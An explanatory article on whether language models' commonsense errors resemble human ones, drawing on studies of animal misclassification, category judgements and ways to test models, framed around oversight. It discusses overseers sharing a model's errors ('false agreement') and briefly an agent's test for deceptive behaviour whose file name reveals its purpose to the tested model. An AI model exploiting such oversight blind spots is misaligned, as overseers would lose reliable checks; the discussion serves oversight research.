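# Do language models make humanlike commonsense errors, and does it matter for oversight?

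## What it means for a model's error to be humanlike

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give wrong answers to easy questions. People commonly make some of these mistakes too, but hardly anyone would make the others. Researchers compare the two kinds because one may be easier to catch when someone checks a model's output.

Pupils often mistake whales for fish because they sort animals by features such as habitat and movement, according to *Common Misconceptions about Mammals*, a teaching resource from Ohio State University's Beyond Penguins and Polar Bears. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine's mistake that can be compared with this one. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the language model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the right answer is 1.

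When a child calls a whale a fish, a teacher can guess that the child will probably make the same mistake about dolphins but get cows right. Someone supervising DeepSeek-V3 learns much less when it miscounts the Ds in a word. A person who can read the word and count to ten would almost never make that mistake, so experience with people doesn't help the supervisor predict the model's other errors. The miscount is easy to catch, though, because the supervisor can count the Ds in two seconds. A humanlike error can be harder to catch because the supervisor may share it, just as a teacher who also thought whales were fish would mark the child's answer correct.

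A commonsense error is a wrong answer to a question about everyday facts, categories or situations that requires no specialist training. A model's error is humanlike if people also tend to get the question wrong and the model gives the wrong answer they tend to give. It is alien if people would hardly ever make it.

### How a language model comes to be wrong

A language model calculates what is likely to come next in a text, and it produces an answer by repeating that step, one small piece at a time. Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its predictions fit a very large collection of text. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding responses that human raters like. Neither stage gives the model a table of checked facts, so an answer can read fluently and still be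 false.

Kalai and colleagues trace models' wrong answers to several causes, some of which produce more humanlike errors than others. Some facts follow no pattern. A person's birthday can't be worked out from their name, so a model tends to produce a plausible date when the real one appeared once in its training text, or never. Their theory predicts that if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Most people would say they didn't know a stranger's birthday, but models often guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this guessing to grading. Most tests of models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score, as it can a student's in a multiple-choice exam.

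Other errors come directly from the training text. People write false things, and a model can reproduce them. This is the most obvious way for a model to make a humanlike error, but Kalai and colleagues note that post-training removes some common misconceptions, so it may happen less often than it seems.

The miscounted Ds have a different origin. Software cuts text into tokens, chunks of characters that often occur together, before the model processes it, and DEEPSEEK arrives as D, EEP, SEE and K. It's tempting to stop there and conclude that the model has no access to the letters. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) gives a reason not to: every token contains a fixed number of Ds, so a model could in principle store those numbers and add them up. Tokens make counting awkward without making it impossible. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, went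 through the word letter by letter and got the count right. (The excerpt that Kalai and colleagues print loses an E along the way, which does no harm to the Ds.)

Errors this elementary have become rare in the best models. By November 2025 the leading ones could count the Rs in "strawberry" when asked directly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) gives examples in which small variations, such as an extra R in the spelling, still produced wrong counts. A year later, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer quickly. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants of one task, and the researchers also estimated how often a model would get all four variants right on four attempts each. On this stricter measure, the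 best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 92.4% across the groups. Across all 18 models, nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. People supervising current models therefore have to find a few elementary errors among many correct answers.

An overseer is the person or second AI system that checks a model's work or decides when to rely on it. A lawyer reading a contract that a model drafted is an overseer, and so is a program that scans another program's answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes one language model checking another as a default tool for oversight, which developers use to grade tests, filter training text and monitor deployed systems. Few overseers can verify everything, so they need to know a model's error profile as well as its accuracy, meaning which questions it gets wrong and which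 wrong answers it gives. Two models may each get 95 questions out of 100 right, but if one fails on five questions about sea mammals and the other on five unrelated questions, the first is much easier to oversee because its errors are all on one topic.

### Four levels of resemblance

Saying that a model errs "like a person" can mean at least four things, each stricter than the one before.

1. The same kinds of question are hard. Example: people and the model both do worse on sea animals than on farm animals.
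2. People and the model miss the same individual questions. Example: both get the whale wrong and the shark right.
3. They give the same wrong answer. Example: both call the whale a fish, and neither calls it a reptile.
4. The same cause produces that answer. Example: both call the whale a fish because both sort animals by where they live.

Evidence that a model's errors are humanlike in one sense doesn't show that they are humanlike in another. Suppose that people and a model each get ten out of twenty questions about sea animals wrong. The topic is equally hard for both, but the model could have missed the same ten questions as people or the other ten.

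This gap also appears, in a milder form, in real data. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with two possible endings. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The right answer is colder, which both people and models often miss. Gemma-4-12b, a fairly small model, matched the human answers best. Across kinds of scenario, its preference for the right ending had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy, but for individual scenarios within a kind, the match was only moderate. An overseer who relied on the 0.89 would overestimate how well they could predict individual failures.

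People and models also don't necessarily find the same kinds of question hard. Kelly and colleagues found a negative correlation, of −0.64, between how hard different kinds of question were for people and for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, and the models did badly at counting objects in pictures, which people found easy. The researchers had picked their questions because models failed on them, so the negative correlation may be weaker in ordinary use. Their result is the opposite of the other study's, probably because the questions differ. More than half of theirs come with images, while the other study's describe everyday situations in words.

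Two systems can miss the same question and give different wrong answers. As *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) puts it, there is only one way to be right and there are many ways to be wrong. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) compares the picture-naming errors of people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, with those of a deliberately disrupted version of LLaVA, a model that handles both images and text. On seven of the ten hardest pictures, the patients' most common error was a string of sounds that isn't a word, while LLaVA's was typically no response or a word with a related meaning.

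Researchers can test whether models and people make the same mistakes only with questions that have several wrong answers. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) uses 3,202 multiple-choice questions from school subjects to test whether, when a model picks a wrong option, it picks the wrong option that most students pick. The soup question has only two options, so everyone who gets it wrong says "warmer", and a match between a model and a person is weaker evidence than it appears.

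The hardest step is inferring from a model's answers what caused them. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two standard methods for sorting a list. The two methods work differently but always return the same output, so nobody could tell them apart by their results. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that making similar errors is necessary but not sufficient for having a similar strategy.

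When a model miscounts letters, it may give the same wrong number as a careless person but reach it through a process with no obvious human counterpart. People make similar mistakes: when Kelly and colleagues asked four people to list the capital letters in a sentence, three of them left one out or added one. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied small open models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, that did little better than chance at counting letters. A simple classifier could often recover the correct count from the models' internal activity, but components in the last layers suppressed it in favour of a wrong one. Several models output "1" for almost everything. The models had to answer in one step with no written reasoning, so the finding may not extend to larger models that write out their counting.

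Allen (2015), in *Preschool children's taxonomic knowledge of animal species*, found that five-year-olds were more likely than three-year-olds to classify dolphins and octopuses as fish, because the older children paid more attention to how an animal moves through water. A model might call a whale a fish for a similar reason, or only because its training text contains that mistake. Asking about whales can't distinguish these causes, but asking about octopuses might help. A child who follows a rule about water would call an octopus a fish too, while a model that only copied the mistake about whales may not. An overseer therefore has some reason to care about the cause of an error, because it determines whether the model's errors will also resemble children's on questions that nobody has tested yet.

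Researchers can look for causes inside a model. Studdiford and Lupyan altered the activity of selected neurons in a model and measured whether its answers became more or less like people's. They couldn't do the same to their human participants, so any claim that people and models share a cause still relies on inferring the human cause from behaviour.

### Anticipating an error and catching one

An overseer can anticipate an error, by predicting before seeing the answer that the model is likely to get the question wrong, or catch it, by recognising that an answer already given is wrong. For example, an editor anticipates errors by sending every date in an article to a fact-checker, and catches one by noticing that a date looks wrong. Someone can be good at one of these and poor at the other, and two claims about humanlike errors have opposite implications for oversight.

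Humanlike errors may be easier to anticipate, because people know how people go wrong. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that life experience makes it fairly easy to guess when and where humans will make mistakes, and that existing safeguards, such as counting the instruments after surgery, suit human mistakes. Some experimental evidence supports the premise. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites work by Vafa and colleagues in which people saw how a human or a language model did on one task and predicted how it would do on another. Their predictions were good for humans but poor for language models. If models failed where people fail, people might be able to predict the models' errors too.

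The argument has a gap, though, because overseers can know how people in general go wrong without knowing which of their own beliefs are wrong. An overseer who believes that whales are fish has no reason to mark the whale question as risky.

The other claim is that humanlike errors are harder to catch, because the overseer may hold the same mistaken belief. Gorbett and colleagues study this problem between two AI systems and call it false agreement, in which neither system objects to a false claim because both accept it. In their example, one system accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false claims. If every error of the more accurate system is also an error of the other, both will accept 5%, ten times as many, even though neither system is less accurate.

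Alien errors may still be hard to catch. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute worry that AI agents doing research will make some mistakes that reviewers struggle to spot because no human colleague would make them. Their example is an agent that writes a test for deceptive behaviour and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. The error is easy to fix, but a reviewer has to think to check the file name. DeepSeek-V3's miscount is easy to catch because the overseer knows from the question exactly what to check, but in plenty of work the overseer doesn't know that in advance.

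The two claims also depend on different levels of resemblance. An overseer can anticipate an error just by knowing that people and the model get the same questions wrong, whatever wrong answers they give. But the overseer will accept the model's wrong answer only if they hold a belief that makes it look right. Someone who thinks whales are fish would still notice that "reptile" is wrong. So a study in which people and models get the same questions wrong is evidence about anticipating errors, but it bears on catching them only if it also shows that the wrong answers match.

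## The mistakes people make about categories

Testing whether a model makes humanlike errors requires knowing what errors people make. Psychologists and science educators have measured these since at least the 1970s, mostly by asking whether something belongs to a category ("is a whale a fish?") or whether a statement about a category is true ("do all ducks lay eggs?"). Many of the answers come from folk taxonomy, the way ordinary people sort living things and objects into kinds. It often differs from scientific classification, though not every difference is a mistake.

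### Misclassified animals

Allen's preschool study, which found older children more willing to call dolphins fish, tested seven category labels with 75 children in the south-east of England, 25 each aged three, four and five. For each label, a child sorted plastic models into those that fitted and those that didn't, then explained some of the choices. On average the children placed 84% of the models correctly for "animal", 72% for "fish" and 68% for "bird", but only 48% for "mammal".

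Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the mammal result probably reflects guesses about an unfamiliar word. The same probably applies to the 44 of 75 children who classed a horse as a reptile. Such guesses are no use as a baseline. A tester needs errors that come from misapplying an idea the child has, because those errors form a pattern.

The children did have an idea of what a fish is, and all 75 recognised a clownfish and two angelfish. They also had an idea of what an insect is, which changed with age. Five-year-olds were better than three-year-olds at picking out real insects, but they also wrongly included more centipedes, mainly because of the legs, and more earthworms, because they live in the ground. Some children said having eight legs was the mark of an insect, which is true of spiders but not insects. Allen concludes that, as with the dolphins, the older children were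 misapplying what they knew about habitat and movement, while the three-year-olds went by looks, which works fairly well.

Names can also mislead. Allen reviews studies from the 1980s in which Trowbridge and Mintzes found that students classified starfish and jellyfish as fish, apparently because their names contain the word "fish". In Allen's own study, only four children gave that reason, all of them five-year-olds.

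Studies of schoolchildren generally find steady improvement after age five, but some errors last for years. In several countries, older pupils still don't count invertebrates as animals, and they classify turtles as amphibians and penguins as mammals. Trowbridge and Mintzes suggested that penguins, being squat and flightless, remind pupils of seals. Braund pointed to nature films in which chicks shelter under a parent's body, which pupils may mistake for suckling.

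The narrow use of "animal" comes instead from everyday English, where the word often means a four-legged land mammal. Allen's five-year-olds, who had more time to learn this usage, did worse on the task than the three-year-olds. School can add to the confusion. Beyond Penguins and Polar Bears mentions pupils who believe that insects aren't animals because their teachers covered the two in separate units.

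For older pupils, the most detailed figures come from South Korea. In *Analyses of Middle School Students' Thoughts Causing Common Mistakes on Animal Classification*, Gim, Hwang and Kim (2012) asked 300 eighth-graders to mark ten statements true or false and give reasons. The pupils had studied animal classification in each of the previous two school years. Results for some of the statements can be compared with an earlier survey by Jeong, Heo and Cha (1991).

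| Statement | Agreed, 2012 | Wrong answers, 1991 | Most common reason in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A salamander is a reptile | 45.3% | – | It is a kind of lizard |
| A turtle is an amphibian | 40.3% | – | It lives in water and on land |
| A snake has no backbone | 31.7% | 53.1% | It bends like an earthworm |
| A penguin is a mammal | 12.7% | 34.9% | It walks on land |
| A whale is a fish | 8.7% | 70.5% | It lives in water |
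| A bat is a bird | 7.7% | 66.9% | It has wings |

The whale error fell sharply, but a difference in ages may explain part of the fall, since the 1991 survey ran from primary to high school. Gim and colleagues attribute the fall to television, online videos and quizzes. One pupil told them that the whale had been a regular quiz question since early childhood and that probably everybody knew the answer. Some pupils who answered correctly did not know how a whale could suckle its young underwater.

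So these pupils seem to have memorised a famous exception while still sorting by habitat. Of those who called the turtle an amphibian, 61% gave its life in water and on land as the reason. The Korean word for amphibian encourages this, since it literally means "living in both". Whales are therefore a poor test of whether someone sorts animals by where they live, and turtles are a better one. (All ten statements were false, so a pupil who tended to tick "true" would seem to have more misconceptions than they really had. A fairer test would mix true and false statements.)

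### Typical members and doubtful ones

Biology supplies an answer for whales and turtles, but many everyday categories have no such standard, and people's judgements about them are less stable. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 Princeton students whether each of 540 things belonged to a category, then asked them again in a second session. Another 24 students rated typicality, which is how good an example of its category a thing is (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin).

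The students agreed with one another, and across sessions, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. They disagreed about moderately typical items, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions.

A common explanation is that people compare each thing with a prototype, a mental summary of the features an ideal member would have. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton (1998) proposes that a person says a thing belongs to the category if its similarity to the prototype exceeds a threshold. If someone's threshold shifted slightly from one week to the next, their answer about bookends could change while their answer about chairs stayed the same.

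Neither answer about bookends is an error, so a tester shouldn't count answers to such items as mistakes. The items can still help test whether a model gives inconsistent answers where people do.

Similarity can also override what adults know about biology. In an earlier experiment that Hampton describes, people read about the offspring of two zebras that, after a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third agreed that it was really a zebra. Hampton allows that some of the others may have thought a diet could change an animal's nature, or may not have been thinking about species at all. Still, the result is some evidence that children don't simply grow out of judging by appearance.

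### How a car seat can be a chair but not furniture

If all car seats are chairs and all chairs are furniture, then all car seats are furniture. Relations that carry over in this way are called transitive. *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories* (Hampton, 1982) showed that people's category judgements are often not transitive.

In the first of two experiments, 20 students judged whether each of 80 objects belonged to a smaller group, such as chairs or lamps, and whether it was furniture. They also judged whether the smaller groups were furniture. When students had accepted a group as furniture, they judged 22% of the time that an object belonged to the group but wasn't furniture. The rate was 21% in the second experiment, which had 22 students and eight broad categories. Hampton had picked objects that he expected to cause trouble, so these figures don't show how often people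 make this mistake in ordinary life.

Take the car seat. All 20 students accepted that a chair is furniture. Asked about a car seat:

- 10 said that it is a chair but not furniture
- 8 said that it is both
- 1 said that it is furniture but not a chair
- 1 said that it is neither

Hampton attributes this to people using different features for the two comparisons. A car seat is like a chair because it has a back and people sit on it. A chair is like other furniture because it has legs and people keep it at home. A car seat has the first set of features but few of the second.

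Loose usage, as when people call a ledge on a cliff a shelf, does not explain the ten students' answers about the car seat well. If they were using "chair" loosely, students who kept to the strict sense should have said that a car seat is neither a chair nor furniture. Only one did, while eight said it was both. Loose usage explains other items better. Across the 44 objects that divided people most, "both" and "neither" were about equally common, and Hampton concluded that double meanings and metaphor could account for no more than half of the items.

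In the second experiment, the students still accepted the broad statements when they judged them again after working through all the awkward objects. Hampton thinks people take "a chair is furniture" to mean that chairs typically are, which makes their answers consistent. He was sure that most of the students would reject "all chairs are furniture" if someone reminded them of the exceptions.

### "All ducks lay eggs"

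A generic is a general statement about a kind that doesn't use "all" or "most", such as "ducks lay eggs". That example sounds true even though male ducks don't lay eggs. "All ducks lay eggs" is false because of the males, yet adults often accept it. Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011), in *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, call this error generic overgeneralisation.

In one study, 56 people online saw statements containing "all", "some" or neither. When the trait belonged to only one sex, as in "all lions have manes", people accepted the "all" version 51% of the time. They accepted only 13% of statements like "all cars have radios" and 14% of those like "all sharks attack swimmers", although they mostly agreed that cars have radios and sharks attack swimmers. People seem to make this error only when they regard the trait as part of what the animal is.

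People who agreed that all ducks lay eggs may not have been making a mistake. They might have taken "all ducks" to mean all species of duck, or only the females. To discourage these readings, Leslie and colleagues told another 27 people to suppose that there were 431 million ducks in the world before asking whether all ducks lay eggs, and gave similar figures for the other kinds. Acceptance fell from 51% to 30%. Some of the original acceptance may therefore have come from loose reading, although the numbers may also have made people more careful. When 16 others put the statements into their own words, they hardly ever mentioned species or females, but they turned 36% of the "all" statements into plain generics.

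People might also accept false "all" statements because they don't know the facts, and this did explain the error for one statement. In a further experiment with 40 people, 73% believed that female cardinals are red, so the researchers dropped "all cardinals are red" from every analysis. For the remaining traits, people usually knew the facts. When they judged the "all" statements before taking a test of the facts, they accepted the "all" statement but rejected a claim that follows from it ("male ducks lay eggs") on 40% of trials. When they took the test first, they still did so on 19%.

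People also made the error when they were offered a true alternative. Another 40 people used a six-point scale to choose between "all ducks lay eggs" and a true statement such as "some ducks don't lay eggs". For traits of this type, the average was almost exactly neutral, but individual answers clustered towards the two ends of the scale, so some people confidently preferred the false statement.

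The researchers think this happens because the mind generalises about kinds by default, and people sometimes skip the extra step that a word like "all" requires. Work with children fits this explanation. In a study by Hollander and colleagues, three-year-olds answered "do all shoes have laces?" just as they answered "do shoes have laces?", while four-year-olds distinguished the two questions. The three-year-olds understood "all", since they could say whether all the crayons were in a box, but they had trouble applying it to a whole kind.

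Accepting "all ducks lay eggs" is a harder error for an overseer to deal with than thinking whales are fish. A reference book would correct the mistake about whales, but people who accept the claim about ducks usually already know that male ducks don't lay eggs and fail to use that knowledge.

### Childhood ideas in adults who know better

Children often treat movement as the sign of life, so they think the sun is alive and plants aren't. Adults have learned otherwise, but Shtulman and Valcarcel (*Ghosts of Theories Past*, 2011) argue that learning suppresses the earlier idea without erasing it. They asked 65 college students to judge 200 statements as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. A child's theory and a scientific one give the same answer for half of the statements, such as "fish are alive", and conflicting answers for the other half, such as "coral is alive" (true) and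 "the sun is alive" (false).

The students did worse on the conflicting statements in all ten subjects. In physiology, which included the statements about what is alive, they got 94% of the ordinary statements right and 71% of the conflicting ones, which took them about half a second longer. Scientific American describes a larger study of the same design, with 150 students, that Shtulman and Valcarcel published the following year.

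Some of these errors must come from plain ignorance. The students got only 47% of the conflicting statements about evolution right, and many people never properly learn the theory. The response times are better evidence for the argument. Shtulman and Valcarcel found that even when students answered correctly, they were reliably slower on conflicting statements in nine of the ten subjects, as if they had to set another answer aside first. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009) found the same sign of conflict in experts. Biology professors at Yale were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living things than at classifying animals.

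None of this measures how much hurrying increases errors. Shtulman and Valcarcel had no unhurried group, so we can't tell from their figures which errors time pressure caused and which the students would have made anyway. A two-response design would help. Each person gives a fast answer and then a considered one, and an error that disappears on the second attempt was due to haste. *From Knowledge to Intuition*, a conference poster by Schoenmakers and De Neys (2026), describes a project that uses this design with counterintuitive science statements.

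### Mistakes and other conventions

A cook who calls a tomato a vegetable is grouping plants by how people eat them, not by botany, and is right for that purpose. It's harder to defend the four students, out of 19, who told Hampton in 1982 that a potato is a vegetable and that vegetables are plants, but that a potato isn't a plant. They may have been picturing a potato served as food, though, rather than one growing.

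The same goes for animals. Hampton points out that most people's concepts of "fish" and "bird" differ from a biologist's. When one of Allen's preschoolers says that something isn't an animal because it's a fish, the child may be using "animal" the way the adults at home do.

Other languages and cultures categorize things differently. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of 144 languages by Brown, who concluded that languages tend to acquire words for fish, birds and snakes before one for mammals. Critics consider Brown's data too rough for firm conclusions. Still, a speaker whose language has no word for mammals can hardly be making a mistake by not using one. In some folk classifications of plants, a scrub oak counts as an oak but not as a tree, even though an oak counts as a tree.

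Religion can also affect how people categorise things. Tema found that pupils aged 10 to 16 in Botswana classed nearly every creature as an animal, but not human beings. He traced this to Christian teaching and traditional African thought, both of which set people apart from animals. The pupils' answer about humans is wrong in biology, but they clearly knew what an animal was.

An answer is an error only if the question makes clear which standard applies. "Is a spider an animal?" doesn't specify a standard, but "Do biologists classify spiders as animals?" does. Someone who answers no to the first question and yes to the second is following a different convention from biologists, while someone who answers no to both is mistaken.

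Testers should check their answer keys with the same care. Leslie and colleagues counted "female goats have horns" as false, and a third of their participants agreed with the statement. In many breeds both sexes have horns, and those participants may simply have known that. Shtulman and Valcarcel counted "fire is composed of matter" as false, which a chemist might dispute, since a flame is largely hot gas.

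### Which people to compare a model with

Whether an error counts as humanlike depends on which people the model is compared with. Calling a whale a fish was common among the Korean pupils of 1991 and much less common among those of 2012, so a model that makes this mistake would seem more humanlike when compared with the earlier group.

Young children make many classification errors and will explain them, which helps a tester who wants to know whether a model sorts by looks or by habitat. But they also guess at words they don't know, and most overseers are unlike them. Experts are useful for finding the ideas that survive years of training. Part of the evidence from the biologists, though, was a delay in answering, which does no harm if an overseer still reaches the right answer.

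For most questions about oversight, it makes sense to compare models with ordinary adults who have time to think. These adults now get many of the famous exceptions right, so the test needs statements like "all lions have manes", which they accept about half the time. Testers should also ask the same people the questions twice, because we can't expect a model to match people's answers more closely than they match their own earlier answers.

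If the overseers will skim hundreds of answers a day, the comparison group should work at that speed too. Otherwise the tester will underestimate how many of the model's errors the overseers would also make.

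## Putting the same questions to a language model

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot "Is a whale a fish?" and it replies that a whale is a mammal. That's only weak evidence that the model avoids the human mistake. It might reply differently to another wording, or to the same wording on a second try. It might also get the whale right but the dugong, a less well-known sea mammal, wrong. The usefulness of the test also depends on what the tester counts as correct and how they interpret the reply.

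### What counts as correct

The tester could use a scientific key, under which a whale is a mammal and any other answer is wrong. This identifies the model's errors but not whether people share them. A folk key lists the answers ordinary people give, so a model makes a humanlike error when it matches the folk key on a question where that key differs from the scientific one. But a folk key with one answer per question hides disagreement among people. Under a key based on the majority of the Korean pupils, a turtle isn't an amphibian, so a model that called it one would look unlike people, even though that mistake was common among the pupils.

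The tester could instead keep the full distribution of human answers. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) argue for this because people disagree even about statements that seem obvious. They used 4,407 short statements from sources such as AI databases, campaign emails and books of aphorisms. Each of 2,046 people, almost all in the United States, had rated 50 statements, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most others would. This gave about 23 ratings per statement. Of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed with it.

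The researchers put the same two questions to 35 models. They measured how often each model sided with the human majority and how often it correctly predicted that majority. A model's score was the square root of the product of these two rates. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3%, and the median person scored 79.4%. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, scored 75.7%. When the researchers compared each model with each person on that person's 50 statements, 25 of the 35 models ranked below the median person.

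These scores don't measure factual error, which is what matters here. A model loses a point for rejecting the aphorism about showing up, as do the nine people who rejected it, but none of them is wrong about a fact. Nearly two thirds of the statements were opinions, and almost all the models scored higher on the factual ones.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether models reproduce the spread of opinion. They treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would agree, then scored each statement on how widely that population shared and recognised the majority view. When they split the real people into two random halves, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.60. The best models' scores had a correlation of only 0.43 with people's, and GPT-4o's had 0.13. One reason is that many models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for statements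 that divided people.

To test for category mistakes, a tester needs both a scientific answer key, to identify the errors, and the distribution of human answers, to measure how common each error is among people.

### Why one wording proves little

Tests of BERT, an early model that Google released in 2018, show how misleading a single wording can be. BERT fills in missing words and can't hold a conversation. In *Word meaning in minds and machines*, Lake and Murphy (2020) gave it sentences with the last word missing and checked which of four categories (bird, insect, mammal or fish) it ranked as most probable. It ranked "mammals" highest for "Whales are ___" but "fish" highest for "A whale is a ___".

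Across 31 animals, BERT got 77% right in the plural and 55% in the singular, compared with 25% for guessing. It gave different answers to the two forms for 16 of the animals. GPT-2, another early model, did better but still gave different answers for 11.

With singular prompts such as "A whale is a ___", BERT misclassified the whale and also classed a horse and a squirrel as birds. Sorting by habitat wouldn't explain the horse and squirrel errors, but a tester who used only the whale prompt might have concluded that BERT sorted animals that way, as children do. A tester who used only plural prompts would have missed the whale error.

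The tester also could not have known in advance whether the singular or the plural form was fairer. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024) reports that when Ravichander and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test with a larger set of words, BERT did worse in the plural, with accuracy falling from 0.68 to 0.44.

Later models are far more capable than BERT, but wording can still change their answers to individual questions. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded questions from four tests without changing their meaning. On one of these, TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 got 76% of the questions right in the original wording and averaged 74% across all the wordings. Yet for 21% of the questions, its grade depended on the wording. Gains on some questions offset losses on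 others, so the overall score barely moved, but a comparison of error profiles could still change with the wording.

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from crude scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 versions of the instructions and answer format on a science test. When they scored Gemma-2, a small open model, by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the versions. When they had a second language model grade the written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. Even so, human graders who checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the questions found seven questions that it answered correctly under some versions and incorrectly under others.

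A sensible precaution is to choose several wordings before the test and report how many produce the error. The human comparison group should see the same wordings, since Studdiford and Lupyan found that changes in framing can cause both people and models to make mistakes.

### How to read the reply

Lake and Murphy had to use probabilities because BERT can't write a reply. With a chatbot, the tester can often use either the probabilities or the written reply.

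Probabilities are graded, so they can show that a model nearly gave the wrong answer. They may also be fairer to small models, which can be poor at making explicit judgements about sentences. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) describes earlier work in which probabilities gave better results than direct questions for small models, but direct questions worked better as models grew.

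But the probabilities may not match what a chatbot writes. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the probabilities for the first word matched chat models' written answers very poorly. In *Look at the Text* (2024), one small model, Gemma-7b, scored 30% on a multiple-choice test by its first-word probabilities and 51% by its written answers, although another, Mistral-7b, scored about 53% either way. For questions about oversight, it's better to score the written answer because that is what the overseer will read.

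A tester needs several replies to each question because chatbots choose their words partly at random. If a model makes a mistake on one try in ten, a single try will miss it 90% of the time, but 23 tries will catch it at least once about 91% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues asked Claude 3 each question 23 times, to match the average number of people who rated each statement, and asked GPT-5 each one 48 times. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) notes that repeated replies give a spread that a tester can compare with the spread of human answers. Still, 23 replies from one model are more like one person answering 23 times than like 23 people answering once.

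The tester must also decide whether the model should reason step by step before it answers. Nguyen and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether "one must discard the prejudice that the truth must be something tangible", and told it to start with "yes" or "no". One reply began with "No" and then explained why the statement was right. When they asked for the explanation first, none of 100 replies ended in "no".

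Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of the Qwen 3 model and found that reasoning improved both accuracy and consistency on average, but it doesn't always help. On tasks about the characters in a text, *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that a newer Qwen model sometimes did better without reasoning, and that reasoning made almost no difference to a Gemma model on four of the easier tasks. It is safest to test with the reasoning setting that the overseers' own system uses. Before treating a model's answers without reasoning as equivalent to hurried human answers, a tester would need to show that the same questions become harder for models without reasoning and for people in a hurry.

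### Famous mistakes and obscure ones

Children's books and quiz pages often say that whales aren't fish, so a model's training text probably contains the correction many times. The model could learn it as an isolated fact, as some of the Korean pupils seem to have done, and still misclassify animals that quizzes don't cover. A test of famous misconceptions would then make the model look less humanlike than it is.

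The evidence for this is indirect. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two small models lost 6 to 10 percentage points when the researchers reworded questions from a public science test. The models may have done better on the original questions because they had seen them in training, but the new wordings may also have been harder to follow. Faghih and colleagues found less consistent results on TruthfulQA. Eight models had lower average accuracy across the wordings than on the original questions, and five had higher.

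Rewording a question about whales is a limited test of familiarity, because the question is still about whales. Changing the animal is a better test, as long as the model knows the relevant facts about the new one. If it doesn't, a wrong answer may just be a guess, like the preschoolers' answers about mammals.

### The whale question, worked through

A tester could replace the single question about whales with these six statements:

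| Statement | Correct answer | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| A whale is a fish | False | It is the famous mistake |
| A whale is a mammal | True | It reverses the first statement, so agreeing is now correct |
| A dugong is a fish | False | It tests the same mistake with a less famous animal |
| A whale shark is a fish | True | It catches a model that has only learned to link "whale" with "not a fish" |
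| All whales produce milk | False | It is true of females only, like "all ducks lay eggs" |
| Male whales produce milk | False | It checks whether the model knows the fact behind the "all" statement |

The correct answers here are scientific, so the instructions should say that the statements are about how biologists classify animals. The tester also needs answers from the comparison group, because a mistake about whale sharks might be common among people too.

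The tester then varies the wording. "A whale is a fish" can become "Whales are fish" or "Is a whale a fish?" They can also ask whether a whale is a fish, a mammal, a reptile or an amphibian, which shows whether the model gives the same wrong answer as people. Adding "not" is a riskier way to reverse a statement. Lake and Murphy cite work by Ettinger in which BERT did especially badly on sentences such as "A shark is not a ___".

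With four wordings of each statement and 20 tries per wording, the tester would collect 480 written replies. Each try should start a new conversation, as in Nguyen and colleagues' study, so that earlier answers can't affect later ones. Comparing the model with reasoning on and off would require another 480 replies.

Agreement with all six statements would be less informative than some other patterns of answers, because the model may simply tend to say yes. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* warns that this tendency can make a model seem more humanlike than it is. The risk is especially high here because people make both the whale mistake and the duck mistake by agreeing with a false statement.

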